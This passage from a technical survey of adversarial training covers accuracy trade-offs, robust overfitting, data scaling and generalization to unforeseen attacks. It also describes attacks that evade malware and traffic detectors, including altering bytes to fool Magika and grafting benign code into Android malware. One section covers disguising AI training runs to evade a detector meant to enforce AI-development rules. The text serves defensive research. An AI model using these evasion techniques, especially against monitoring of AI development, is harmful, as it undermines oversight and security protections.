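Whether losing a few points of accuracy matters depends on how common attacks are, because the loss affects every ordinary input and the benefit comes only when someone attacks. If every error is equally bad and every attack is as strong as AutoAttack, the figures in the table imply that the network of Mądry and colleagues makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. For the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the threshold is about 1.5%. Missing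 an attack is often much worse than mislabelling an ordinary input, which lowers both thresholds. But a defender who expects one attack in a million inputs would have to consider a missed attack enormously worse to justify using either network.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling some accidental changes to its inputs. In an example on Ecosyste.ms, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three robust networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. But adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur.

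#### Is the loss unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used a simple artificial classification problem to argue that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

Each example has a label, +1 or −1, one strong input and, say, 100 weak inputs. The strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak input is random with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is only slightly on the label's side, at 0.3 for positive examples and −0.3 for negative ones.

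A classifier that averages the 100 weak inputs is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.6 can shift the mean of every weak input from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.6 can't turn the strong input from +1 to a negative number, so a classifier that uses only that input is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

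Could a cleverer classifier have both? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not. Consider a positive example whose strong input is correct. After the attack, its strong input is positive and its weak inputs look negative. Unattacked negative examples whose strong input is wrong look exactly the same, and they make up 5% of the negative examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it must answer "negative" at least four times out of five when it sees this pattern. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong input right, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong input is right with probability p and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

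robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

The proof is sound, so the replies concern whether real images are like this.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart real images are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020). In CIFAR-10, even the closest images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in the L-infinity norm. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can't move two images that far apart to the same point. So a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images is possible in principle, and the loss of accuracy must come from the way networks learn. In the artificial problem, the attacker can make the two classes overlap. I find this reply persuasive for the images in the dataset, but it doesn't show that a network could learn such a classifier from 50,000 examples.

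In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues instead objected to the definition of robust accuracy. They argued that requiring the same output everywhere within the budget makes a network smoother than the data warrant, and they relaxed that requirement. The change made little difference in practice. On RobustBench, their largest network has 89.0% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy, compared with 88.5% and 64.2% for an earlier network with the same architecture and the same number of extra generated images.

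Combining an ordinary network with a robust one has worked better. MixedNUTS, which mixes their outputs, reaches 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the leaderboard's ordinary network, which means much of the loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable.

### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Overfitting does surprisingly little harm in ordinary training of large networks, and developers often train until the network fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that training this long does substantial harm in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks, usually soon after the first cut in the size of the training steps, and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images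 keeps rising.

In a typical case from *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), a CIFAR-10 network reached 54.2% accuracy against 100-step PGD at its best epoch but only 47.1% at its last. The decline is gradual and the search for attacks still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The network has learned to resist attacks on its particular training images.

The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images and keep the network from its best epoch. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including stronger regularization and data augmentation, and found that none alone did much better than stopping early. They also found that early stopping gave plain PGD training about the same robust accuracy as newer methods such as TRADES. The leaderboard figures are consistent with this, at 53.4% for their network and 53.1% for TRADES, though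 their network is larger.

### Why robustness needs more ordinary data

Robust overfitting suggests that the training set is too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an accurate one, even for a very simple problem.

In their model, each input is a list of d numbers. Positive examples scatter around a centre θ and negative examples around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every number:

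x ∼ N(yθ, σ²I), with ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ = c × d^(1/4)

Here y is the label and c is a small constant. The theorem has two parts:

- One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, however large d is.
- Against an L-infinity budget of ε, any learning method that sees fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples does little better than guessing on average over possible centres. About ε²√d examples are enough (for budgets up to 1/4 that are not very small).

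To see where the gap comes from, suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and each coordinate of the centre is +1 or −1. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get the weights w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

With one training example, each weight is a true value of size 1 plus noise of typical size 5. On a clean test input, the noise mostly cancels out over 10,000 terms. The margin averages 10,000 and varies by about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker can subtract ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and the noise in the weights increases ‖w‖₁. At ε = 0.25, the attacker subtracts about 10,200, which makes more than half the answers wrong.

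With ten training examples, averaging shrinks the noise in the weights. The attacker can now remove only about 3,800 from a margin that still averages 10,000, so the attack almost never succeeds. As d grows, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with √d.

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. Robust accuracy kept improving with more images, and on MNIST it did so long after clean accuracy had levelled off. They also found that the extra need for data disappears if every input number is +1 or −1 before the attack, because a classifier can round the attacked numbers back to those values. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network reduced the number of training images it needed.

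In these cases, the learner is short of ordinary examples. The learner in the theorem knows exactly what the attacker can do, and Mądry and colleagues could compute a new attack on each of their 50,000 training images as often as they liked. More attacks on the same images would not have shown what other images look like. A defender with millions of harmless files and five captured attacks is short of attacks instead, and more harmless files won't show what a new attack might do.

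### Unlabelled and generated images

If adversarial training needs more ordinary images, they can be unlabelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones, and then did adversarial training on both. They proved that this removes the need for extra labels in the Gaussian model. In the numerical case above, a classifier trained on one example would label the other nine correctly almost every time. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 59.5% robust accuracy.

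Later teams generated the additional images with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues did this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and another team used newer generators in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). RobustBench has results for one architecture with four different training sets:

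| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With extra real images (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Other details of the training changed too, so the extra images may not account for all of the gain. But the extra data raised clean and robust accuracy together, which fits better with the view that much of the conflict between them comes from having too little data than with the view that it is a fixed property of the images.

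### What scaling can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss, which combines clean and attacked performance:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get. Both B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

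The formula implied that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. In practice, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder did about one point better with the same computing budget. A larger run, with 300 million different generated images, produced the 73.7% in the first table.

It predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record run used a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and this one assumes today's training methods, so the rough estimate of compute is more informative than the exact ceiling.

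Invalid test images may account for part of the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. The raters judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people from one team is a small sample, but the finding qualifies the earlier argument that CIFAR-10's classes are far apart. A change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a person sees, even though it is too small to turn one photograph in the dataset into another.

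Robust networks still don't classify images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently assigned different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Another 17 robust networks, which had not been used to make the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

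On ImageNet, scaling has recently brought larger gains. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web and reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous best. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then fine-tuned briefly on full-sized images with three-step PGD. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points.

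### Test images far from the training data

The need for ordinary data also shows up in individual images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how far each test image was from its five nearest training images, using the features a network computes rather than raw pixels. After adversarial training, attacks succeeded more often on test images that were farther from their nearest training images.

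Differences between datasets followed a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded on 37.9% of correctly classified test images for CIFAR-10, whose training and test images differed most, and on 6.4% for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures whose training and test images were most alike. The Fashion-MNIST network was harder to attack than the one for MNIST digits despite its lower clean accuracy, so robustness did not depend only on how easy the images were to classify.

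An adversarially trained network can have "blind spots", which are ordinary-looking images that it classifies correctly but that are still easy to attack. Slightly lowering the contrast of MNIST digits and adding a faint grey background was enough to produce them. With contrast at 90% and a small grey shift, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues still had 98.5% clean accuracy, but the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 82.5%, even though the attacker's budget was reduced in proportion to the contrast.

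Distance from the training data doesn't fully explain this result, because by Zhang and colleagues' own measure the altered digits were barely farther from the training set than the originals. Another likely cause is that the MNIST network had learned to round pixels towards black or white, as Mądry and colleagues found when they inspected it, and rounding works less well when the background is grey. Training on digits with varied contrast would probably fix this weakness. Photographs vary in many more ways, and Zhang and colleagues doubted that any practical amount of data could cover every blind spot for them.

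## Attacks that were not in the training set

An adversarially trained network can fail on unfamiliar images and on unfamiliar attacks. An attack can be new in three ways. The attacker may apply the training attack to a new input, search the same set of allowed changes more thoroughly, or make a kind of change that training never included. Protection usually carries over fairly well to new inputs, less reliably to better searches, and often poorly to new kinds of change.

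### New examples and better searches

When the attacks are recomputed at every training step, much of the protection extends to new examples, as the robust accuracies on test images in the previous section show.

Training on a fixed set of attacks gives much narrower protection. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, computed attacks on a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images, added them to the training data and retrained the network's last layers. The retrained network resisted 90% of the original attacks, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point. But running the same attack methods against the retrained network produced new adversarial examples without much difficulty. The paper gives no success rate for these new attacks, and the earlier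 layers, which were not retrained, may have kept weaknesses that full retraining would have removed.

A better search within the same perturbation budget usually lowers a properly trained network's accuracy under attack by a few percentage points, as AutoAttack did with the network of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy can fall much further if training has masked the gradients, which can happen even when training uses PGD.

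In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained one MNIST network on gradient attacks in three norms: L-infinity, L2 and L1 (the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes). The network seemed robust to all three, but gradient-free attacks within the same budgets cut its accuracy to about 50%.

The cause was the rounding trick that MNIST networks tend to learn. The first layer ignored any pixel darker than a threshold, which was set so that an L-infinity attack could never push a black pixel past it. An L1 or L2 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels and push them well past the threshold. But the output doesn't change until a pixel crosses it, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search for these attacks. Training therefore missed most of the damaging L1 and L2 attacks. Networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks alone did not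 learn this trick, and their robustness to those attacks seemed genuine.

### Larger budgets

The simplest way for an attacker to go beyond the training attack is to keep the norm and make larger changes. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network at five L-infinity budgets and tested each version at all five with 20-step PGD:

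| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Protection declines gradually as the attack exceeds the training budget. The network trained at 1/255 classifies 20.5% of images correctly against changes eight times as large, while an ordinary network gets none right. That is about half of what training at 8/255 achieves. However, training at the largest budget lowers clean accuracy by 9 points compared with training at 1/255.

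Hou and Liu also trained a single network at all five budgets, with the budget as an extra input that adjusts its inner layers. On CIFAR-10, it came within about a point of the best specialised network at every budget, and sometimes did better. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, a larger version of it reached only 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for a specialised network.

### Why robustness to one norm can cost another

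Larger changes of the same kind as those used in training exploit the same weaknesses, but a different kind of change may exploit the features that a network learned to rely on during adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong input matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak inputs are each slightly correlated with it, with a mean of 0.3 or −0.3 depending on the label.

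The robust choice against an L-infinity budget of 0.6 was to use only the strong input. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 instead has exactly enough to change the strong input from +1 to −1. Spreading that budget over the 100 weak inputs would shift each by only 0.02, which hardly matters. The robust choice is now to ignore the strong input and average the weak ones.

No classifier can resist both attacks. When the L-infinity attacker reverses the weak inputs of a positive example, the result has the same distribution as a negative example whose strong input the L1 attacker has reversed. In both cases, the strong input is positive 95% of the time and the weak inputs lean negative. A classifier that labels such inputs positive fails under the L1 attack, and one that labels them negative fails under the L-infinity attack. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks therefore average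 at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for rotations and shifts, in which the attacker hides the strong input among the weak ones by moving it to another position.

The conflict is less extreme in real images, because an image has many features and some withstand several kinds of change. To measure the conflict on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used union accuracy, the share of images a network still gets right when the attacker can choose the worst attack for each image. They trained networks on two kinds of attack by computing both for every image and keeping the one that caused the higher loss.

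| Trained on | Accuracy under L-infinity attacks | Union accuracy, L-infinity and L1 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 attacks | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both | – | 61.1% |

Training on L1 attacks gave considerable protection against L-infinity attacks, but training on L-infinity attacks gave little against L1. Training on both worked best. The network trained only on L1 attacks reached 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks. Without any conflict between the two kinds of robustness, the union accuracy of the network trained on both could have reached the same figure, about five points more than it achieved.

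Rotations and shifts had even less in common with pixel changes. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, and one trained only on L-infinity attacks had a union accuracy of 8.7%. Training on both raised union accuracy to 65.7%. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change, a mixture still partly new to the network, cut that to 56.0%.

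### Unforeseen attacks

Tramèr and Boneh trained on every component of the attacks they tested. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, kept the test attacks out of training. Their six attacks were an L1 attack, one that warps the image, one that alters its compressed JPEG form, and three that add fog, snow or textured noise. Each attack adjusts its effect to do the most damage, so the snowflakes, for example, are lighter than in random snowfall but more harmful.

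Accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore expressed a network's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy that training against that attack can achieve, using a range of attack sizes. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained against the attack. They used a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
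|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2, best budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 16/255 made the network better at resisting L-infinity attacks but worse at resisting all other attacks. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have seen steady progress and missed the decline.

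Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but their results are more encouraging than that. L2 training more than tripled the ordinary network's score and helped against every unforeseen attack except fog, including several that look nothing like an L2 change. Still, it gave only about half the robustness that knowing the attack in advance would have given. Adding L-infinity attacks doubled the computation and gained almost nothing, so training against a second attack type doesn't necessarily help much against a third.

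AugMix, which mixes random edits of each training image, gave some protection without using any adversarial examples. It raised one ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and did not lower its clean accuracy.

Developers who train on the same attacks can also get quite different protection against new ones, depending on which network they start with. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 40 pretrained networks that were fine-tuned on six small datasets, using only L-infinity attacks, and then tested on L1 and L2 attacks and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, often did best if they had been pretrained on large labelled datasets. Adversarially pretrained networks had a clear advantage only when little computation was available for fine-tuning.

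### Training on many types at once

If training on some types of attack gives little protection against others, a defender can add more types to the training. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of types if the defender computes every attack for every image. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 types, including the three norms and 17 visible effects such as fog, blur and changes of colour.

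One study measured how training on one type of attack affects robustness to others. It started with a CIFAR-10 network already robust to L-infinity attacks, fine-tuned it on one attack type after another for three epochs each, and recorded every change in robust accuracy. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most attacks that add visible effects, but training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. Over all pairs of attacks, the losses outweighed the gains.

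One remedy is to choose an attack type before each training step. The algorithm favours types it has seldom tried, and types where recent training has lowered the loss on both that type and others. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Ten epochs of fine-tuning raised average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%, with the three norms counting for half of the average.

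Most of that gain came from training on all the types, regardless of how the algorithm chose between them. Picking one at random reached 51.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. The best method that computed all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.1% but took about twenty times as long. A defender who can compute many kinds of attack therefore need not spend much more time to train on more of them.

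The results of Wang and colleagues are weaker evidence about attacks left out of training. When they added the visible effects in groups of three, the overall average rose steadily, while robustness in the three norms fell slightly. Robustness to two of the groups improved clearly only once those groups were in the training, and adding one group slightly reduced robustness to two others.

Average accuracy across attack types can also hide a serious weakness to one of them, and an attacker who is free to choose will use that one. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy can never be higher than accuracy under the most damaging single attack type.

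### Continual robust training

A defender often learns about attack types one at a time, after the model is already in use. Retraining from scratch for each one would be slow. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied training a model once on the known attack and then fine-tuning it briefly whenever a new one appears.

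Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used a sequence of four attacks: L2 changes, small spatial distortions, L-infinity changes and shifts in colour. The first stage lasted 100 epochs and each later stage ten. To the usual loss on attacked images, they added a penalty:

λ × average over images x of [ max over x′ ∈ C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of raw scores the network gives the classes, C(x) is the set of changed versions of x that the current attack allows, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is large when an allowed change moves the scores a long way, whether or not the predicted class changes. It resembles the second term of TRADES but uses the straight-line distance between the scores.

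This approach relies on a bound on how much worse one attack can be than another. Up to a constant factor and a sampling error, the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks is at most the sum of the average distances that each attack can move the scores. Making the scores less sensitive shrinks the bound. But a defender can compute this distance only for a known attack. The guarantee for an unknown attack depends on its distance shrinking too, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

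The table gives robust accuracy when each later stage trained only on the newest attack. The first figure in each pair is without the penalty and the second is with it.

| After training on | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7 / 69.8% | 2.1 / 48.2% | 28.4 / 34.0% | 44.9 / 65.5% |
| then spatial | 45.5 / 62.2% | 54.5 / 61.5% | 6.1 / 21.4% | 42.0 / 70.9% |
| then L-infinity | 70.5 / 69.2% | 11.2 / 47.3% | 41.6 / 42.1% | 63.5 / 68.6% |
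| then colour | 66.5 / 61.6% | 3.9 / 25.8% | 29.6 / 27.4% | 69.0 / 69.3% |

In the first row, the penalty raised accuracy under spatial attacks from 2.1% to 48.2% before the network had trained on any. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and doubled the training time.

The spatial column shows the forgetting. Without the penalty, fine-tuning raised accuracy under spatial attacks to 54.5%, but two stages later it had fallen to 3.9%, almost its starting level. The penalty slowed this loss but didn't stop it. Learning about spatial attacks also lowered accuracy under L2 attacks by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 points with it.

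Mixing old attacks into each later stage worked much better than training on the newest attack alone. With the penalty and a mixture that favoured whichever attacks were causing the most loss, the final union accuracy over all four types was 34.9%. Training each stage on only the newest attack gave 19.2% with the penalty and 2.5% without it. Training from scratch on all four reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence. Training from scratch also did better than the sequence on CIFAR-100 and on a small subset of ImageNet.

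The jump from 2.1% to 48.2% is also unusually large. In a broader test with a lighter penalty, Dai and colleagues trained on L2 attacks and measured accuracy under 12 attack types. The penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%. Union accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.9%, so an attacker who could choose among the 12 would still have succeeded about 94% of the time. A penalty based on random noise, which needs no search for attacks, raised the average about as much, although using random noise during later fine-tuning tended to do harm.

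### Leave-one-family-out testing

Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of their data. With attacks, a random split puts variants of the same trick in both the training and test sets, so a good score shows only that the model recognises new examples of known attacks. To estimate performance against a new trick, the tester has to keep a whole attack family out of the training data. In leave-one-family-out testing, the tester trains the model on all families but one, measures how many attacks from the missing family it catches, and repeats this for each family.

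*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used this method on a classifier that detects whether a graphics chip is training an AI model. Governments or cloud companies might use such a classifier to enforce rules on AI development. It takes in nine physical signals, such as power use and temperature, once a second. Because it is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the defence was adversarial retraining on collected examples rather than gradient-based adversarial training. Each attack was a real training run disguised as other work.

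In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to evade the current detector, then retrained it on those disguises. They ended with 20 families of disguises. In the last round, the attacker could inspect the detector's internal workings. For each held-out test, they trained the detector on undisguised work and all but one family, then tested it on the family they had left out.

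| Round | Detector before retraining | Retrained, family included | Retrained, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 71–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 5 (attacker sees the detector) | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

With whole families held out of training, the average detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2% for all 20, whereas a random split would have made the detector look perfect. Detection was below 90% for five families, and the lowest rate was 42.6%.

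Even these held-out rates probably overstate how well the detector would do against new attacks. Rahman and Tajdari added new measurements to the detector after seeing what had fooled it, so a family could influence the design even when its examples were missing from the training data. Some later families also adapt earlier tricks to groups of chips, so when one of them is held out, a similar family remains in the training data. The detector's results before each retraining are a harsher test, because they show how it did when someone first tried a new disguise on it.

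### Whether retraining only moves the weakness

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues call adversarial training "a never-ending defense", because each retrained model has new weaknesses that the next attacker can find. Their experiment supports this only for a fixed set of attacks and a partly retrained network. Dai and colleagues provide better evidence. In their sequence, a network trained only on the newest attack lost almost everything it had learned about an earlier one. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game exploited the same kind of forgetting. In the chip-monitoring study, an attacker who could inspect a detector hardened over four rounds still found a disguise that the detector caught only 6% of the time.

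The opposing view is that training on a wide enough range of attacks teaches a model something that new attacks share with old ones. In Kang and colleagues' tests, L2 training helped against snow and warping, which are very different from L2 changes. Rahman and Tajdari found that the lowest held-out detection rate rose from 59% in the first round to 98% in the fourth. They offer a physical reason to expect this, which is that training a model takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same amount of data. A disguise can spread out the energy used for training or reduce the amount of training, but it cannot remove that energy use.

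Keeping old attacks in the training can reduce a model's overall weakness to a growing list of known attacks, rather than only moving it. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, ordinary L2 training gave a union accuracy of 1.2% over the four attacks, and training on the full sequence with old attacks mixed in raised it to 34.9%.

The evidence that training on a wider range of attacks protects against attacks outside the training set is weaker. Adding L-infinity to L2 attacks hardly helped against unforeseen ones, and the detector's held-out rates fell again once the attacker could study it. A wider range seems to help most when a new attack has to leave some trace that the old ones also left, as disguised training runs do in their energy use. An attacker who can choose freely among fog, warping and colour shifts has no comparable constraint.

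The 92.2% held-out average is a reasonable guide if attackers pick their tricks without knowing which ones work. If an attacker can try several and keep the best, the 42.6% for the worst held-out family is a better guide. A defender who hopes to broaden the training set with machine-generated prompts, or with easily generated attacks that stand in for real files, could test this by holding out a family of real attacks, but only after collecting enough real attacks to leave one family out of training.

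## Making attack examples that are valid

An image classifier takes pixels as input, so when PGD changes that input, the result is already a picture an attacker could use. Most detectors of malware and hostile network traffic instead receive a list of measurements that software has extracted from each file or connection. To exploit a computed change to that list, an attacker has to produce a real file or real traffic that has the new measurements and still works as an attack, which is sometimes impossible. A defender who wants to train on realistic attacks has the same problem.

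### Feature space and problem space

Researchers call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of possible measurement lists the feature space. The feature mapping, written φ, takes an object z and returns its features x:

x = φ(z)

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why an attacker usually can't reverse this mapping. Many objects can share the same features. For example, two PDF files may contain the same number of each keyword but do entirely different things. Some feature lists don't correspond to any object. The mapping also tends to have no usable gradient, because a feature such as "this app asks to send text messages" can only be 0 or 1. An attacker can use the model's gradient to work out which features to change, but not how to edit the file to change them.

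Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A detector might receive the total number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. In real traffic, these always satisfy

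total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

Suppose a hijacked computer sends 12,000 bytes over 10 connections, or 1,200 bytes per connection. PGD changes the three numbers independently, so it might raise the total to 12,300, lower the connections to 9.7 and raise the bytes per connection to 1,230. The result is invalid because the number of connections must be whole and because 9.7 × 1,230 is 11,931, not 12,300. An attacker could open 9 connections of 1,230 bytes each, but the total would then fall to 11,070, whereas PGD raised it to follow the gradient.

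Dyrmishi and colleagues found that none of PGD's botnet examples satisfied the known rules of this kind. Much of the research on intrusion detection has the same weakness. A universal attack applies a single fixed change to every input. According to *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), no earlier universal attack on intrusion detectors had respected the exact mathematical relationships between features. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri changes traffic features directly and treats the successes only as weaknesses of the model, since the changed features may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

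Some detectors run a suspicious program and analyse a report of what it did. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied one used by a commercial antivirus company and concluded that adversarial training was "not applicable out of the box" there either.

### What makes an example valid

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for an attack in the problem space:

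- The attacker must have a way to make the change. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- The changed object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice people run both through a set of tests.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check automatically.
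- The change must survive any processing that comes before the model, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

An example can meet some of these conditions and fail others. One early attack on Android detectors only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that lists the permissions an app requests. The malware still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by deleting permissions that the app never used. In network traffic, *PLAA* (2026) builds its attacks packet by packet, so they can exist on a real network. The traffic may still look odd, so the paper also measures how far its packet lengths, timing and rate differ from the original attack's.

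The size of the change doesn't determine whether an attack example is valid. For images, keeping the change small roughly guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing, but one carelessly changed byte can stop a program from running. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still a valid attack if it still does its damage. They attacked Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify a file's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, which could send the file to a scanner unsuited to catching it. They report the number of bytes as a measure of how hard the attack is, not as a limit on what an attacker would do.

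Keeping an object valid usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Suppose the attacker wants the change δ and makes a series of edits T to the object z. The new features are

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For instance, a new call to a system function needs suitable inputs and may need supporting code, and both can change the features too. These side effects may help or hurt the attack, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. In general, an attacker has to build the altered program and measure it to learn what they are.

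Pierazzi and colleagues showed that making valid attack examples is practical for Android apps. Their attack copies working code from harmless apps into malware. It only adds code, so the malicious part stays intact. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they made thousands of malicious apps that evaded both a leading detector and a version of it hardened against attack. Each app typically took a few minutes to make.

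They also proved two results that connect the two spaces. A valid attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model. If the attacker can also set every feature to any permitted value, as with pixels, then each successful change to the features has a valid counterpart. In most security problems, a change to the features that fools the model may have no matching file. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that no generator can produce an evading file for every detector and every piece of malware, because some detector may catch all of a file's working variants. But as with gradient masking, a failed search doesn't prove that a detector is robust.

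These results suggest that a defender could train a model on altered feature values, which are easy to produce, without building any files. Every valid attack changes the feature values in some way, so a model that withstood all changes up to a large enough size would also withstand the valid attacks.

### Can invalid examples stand in for valid ones?
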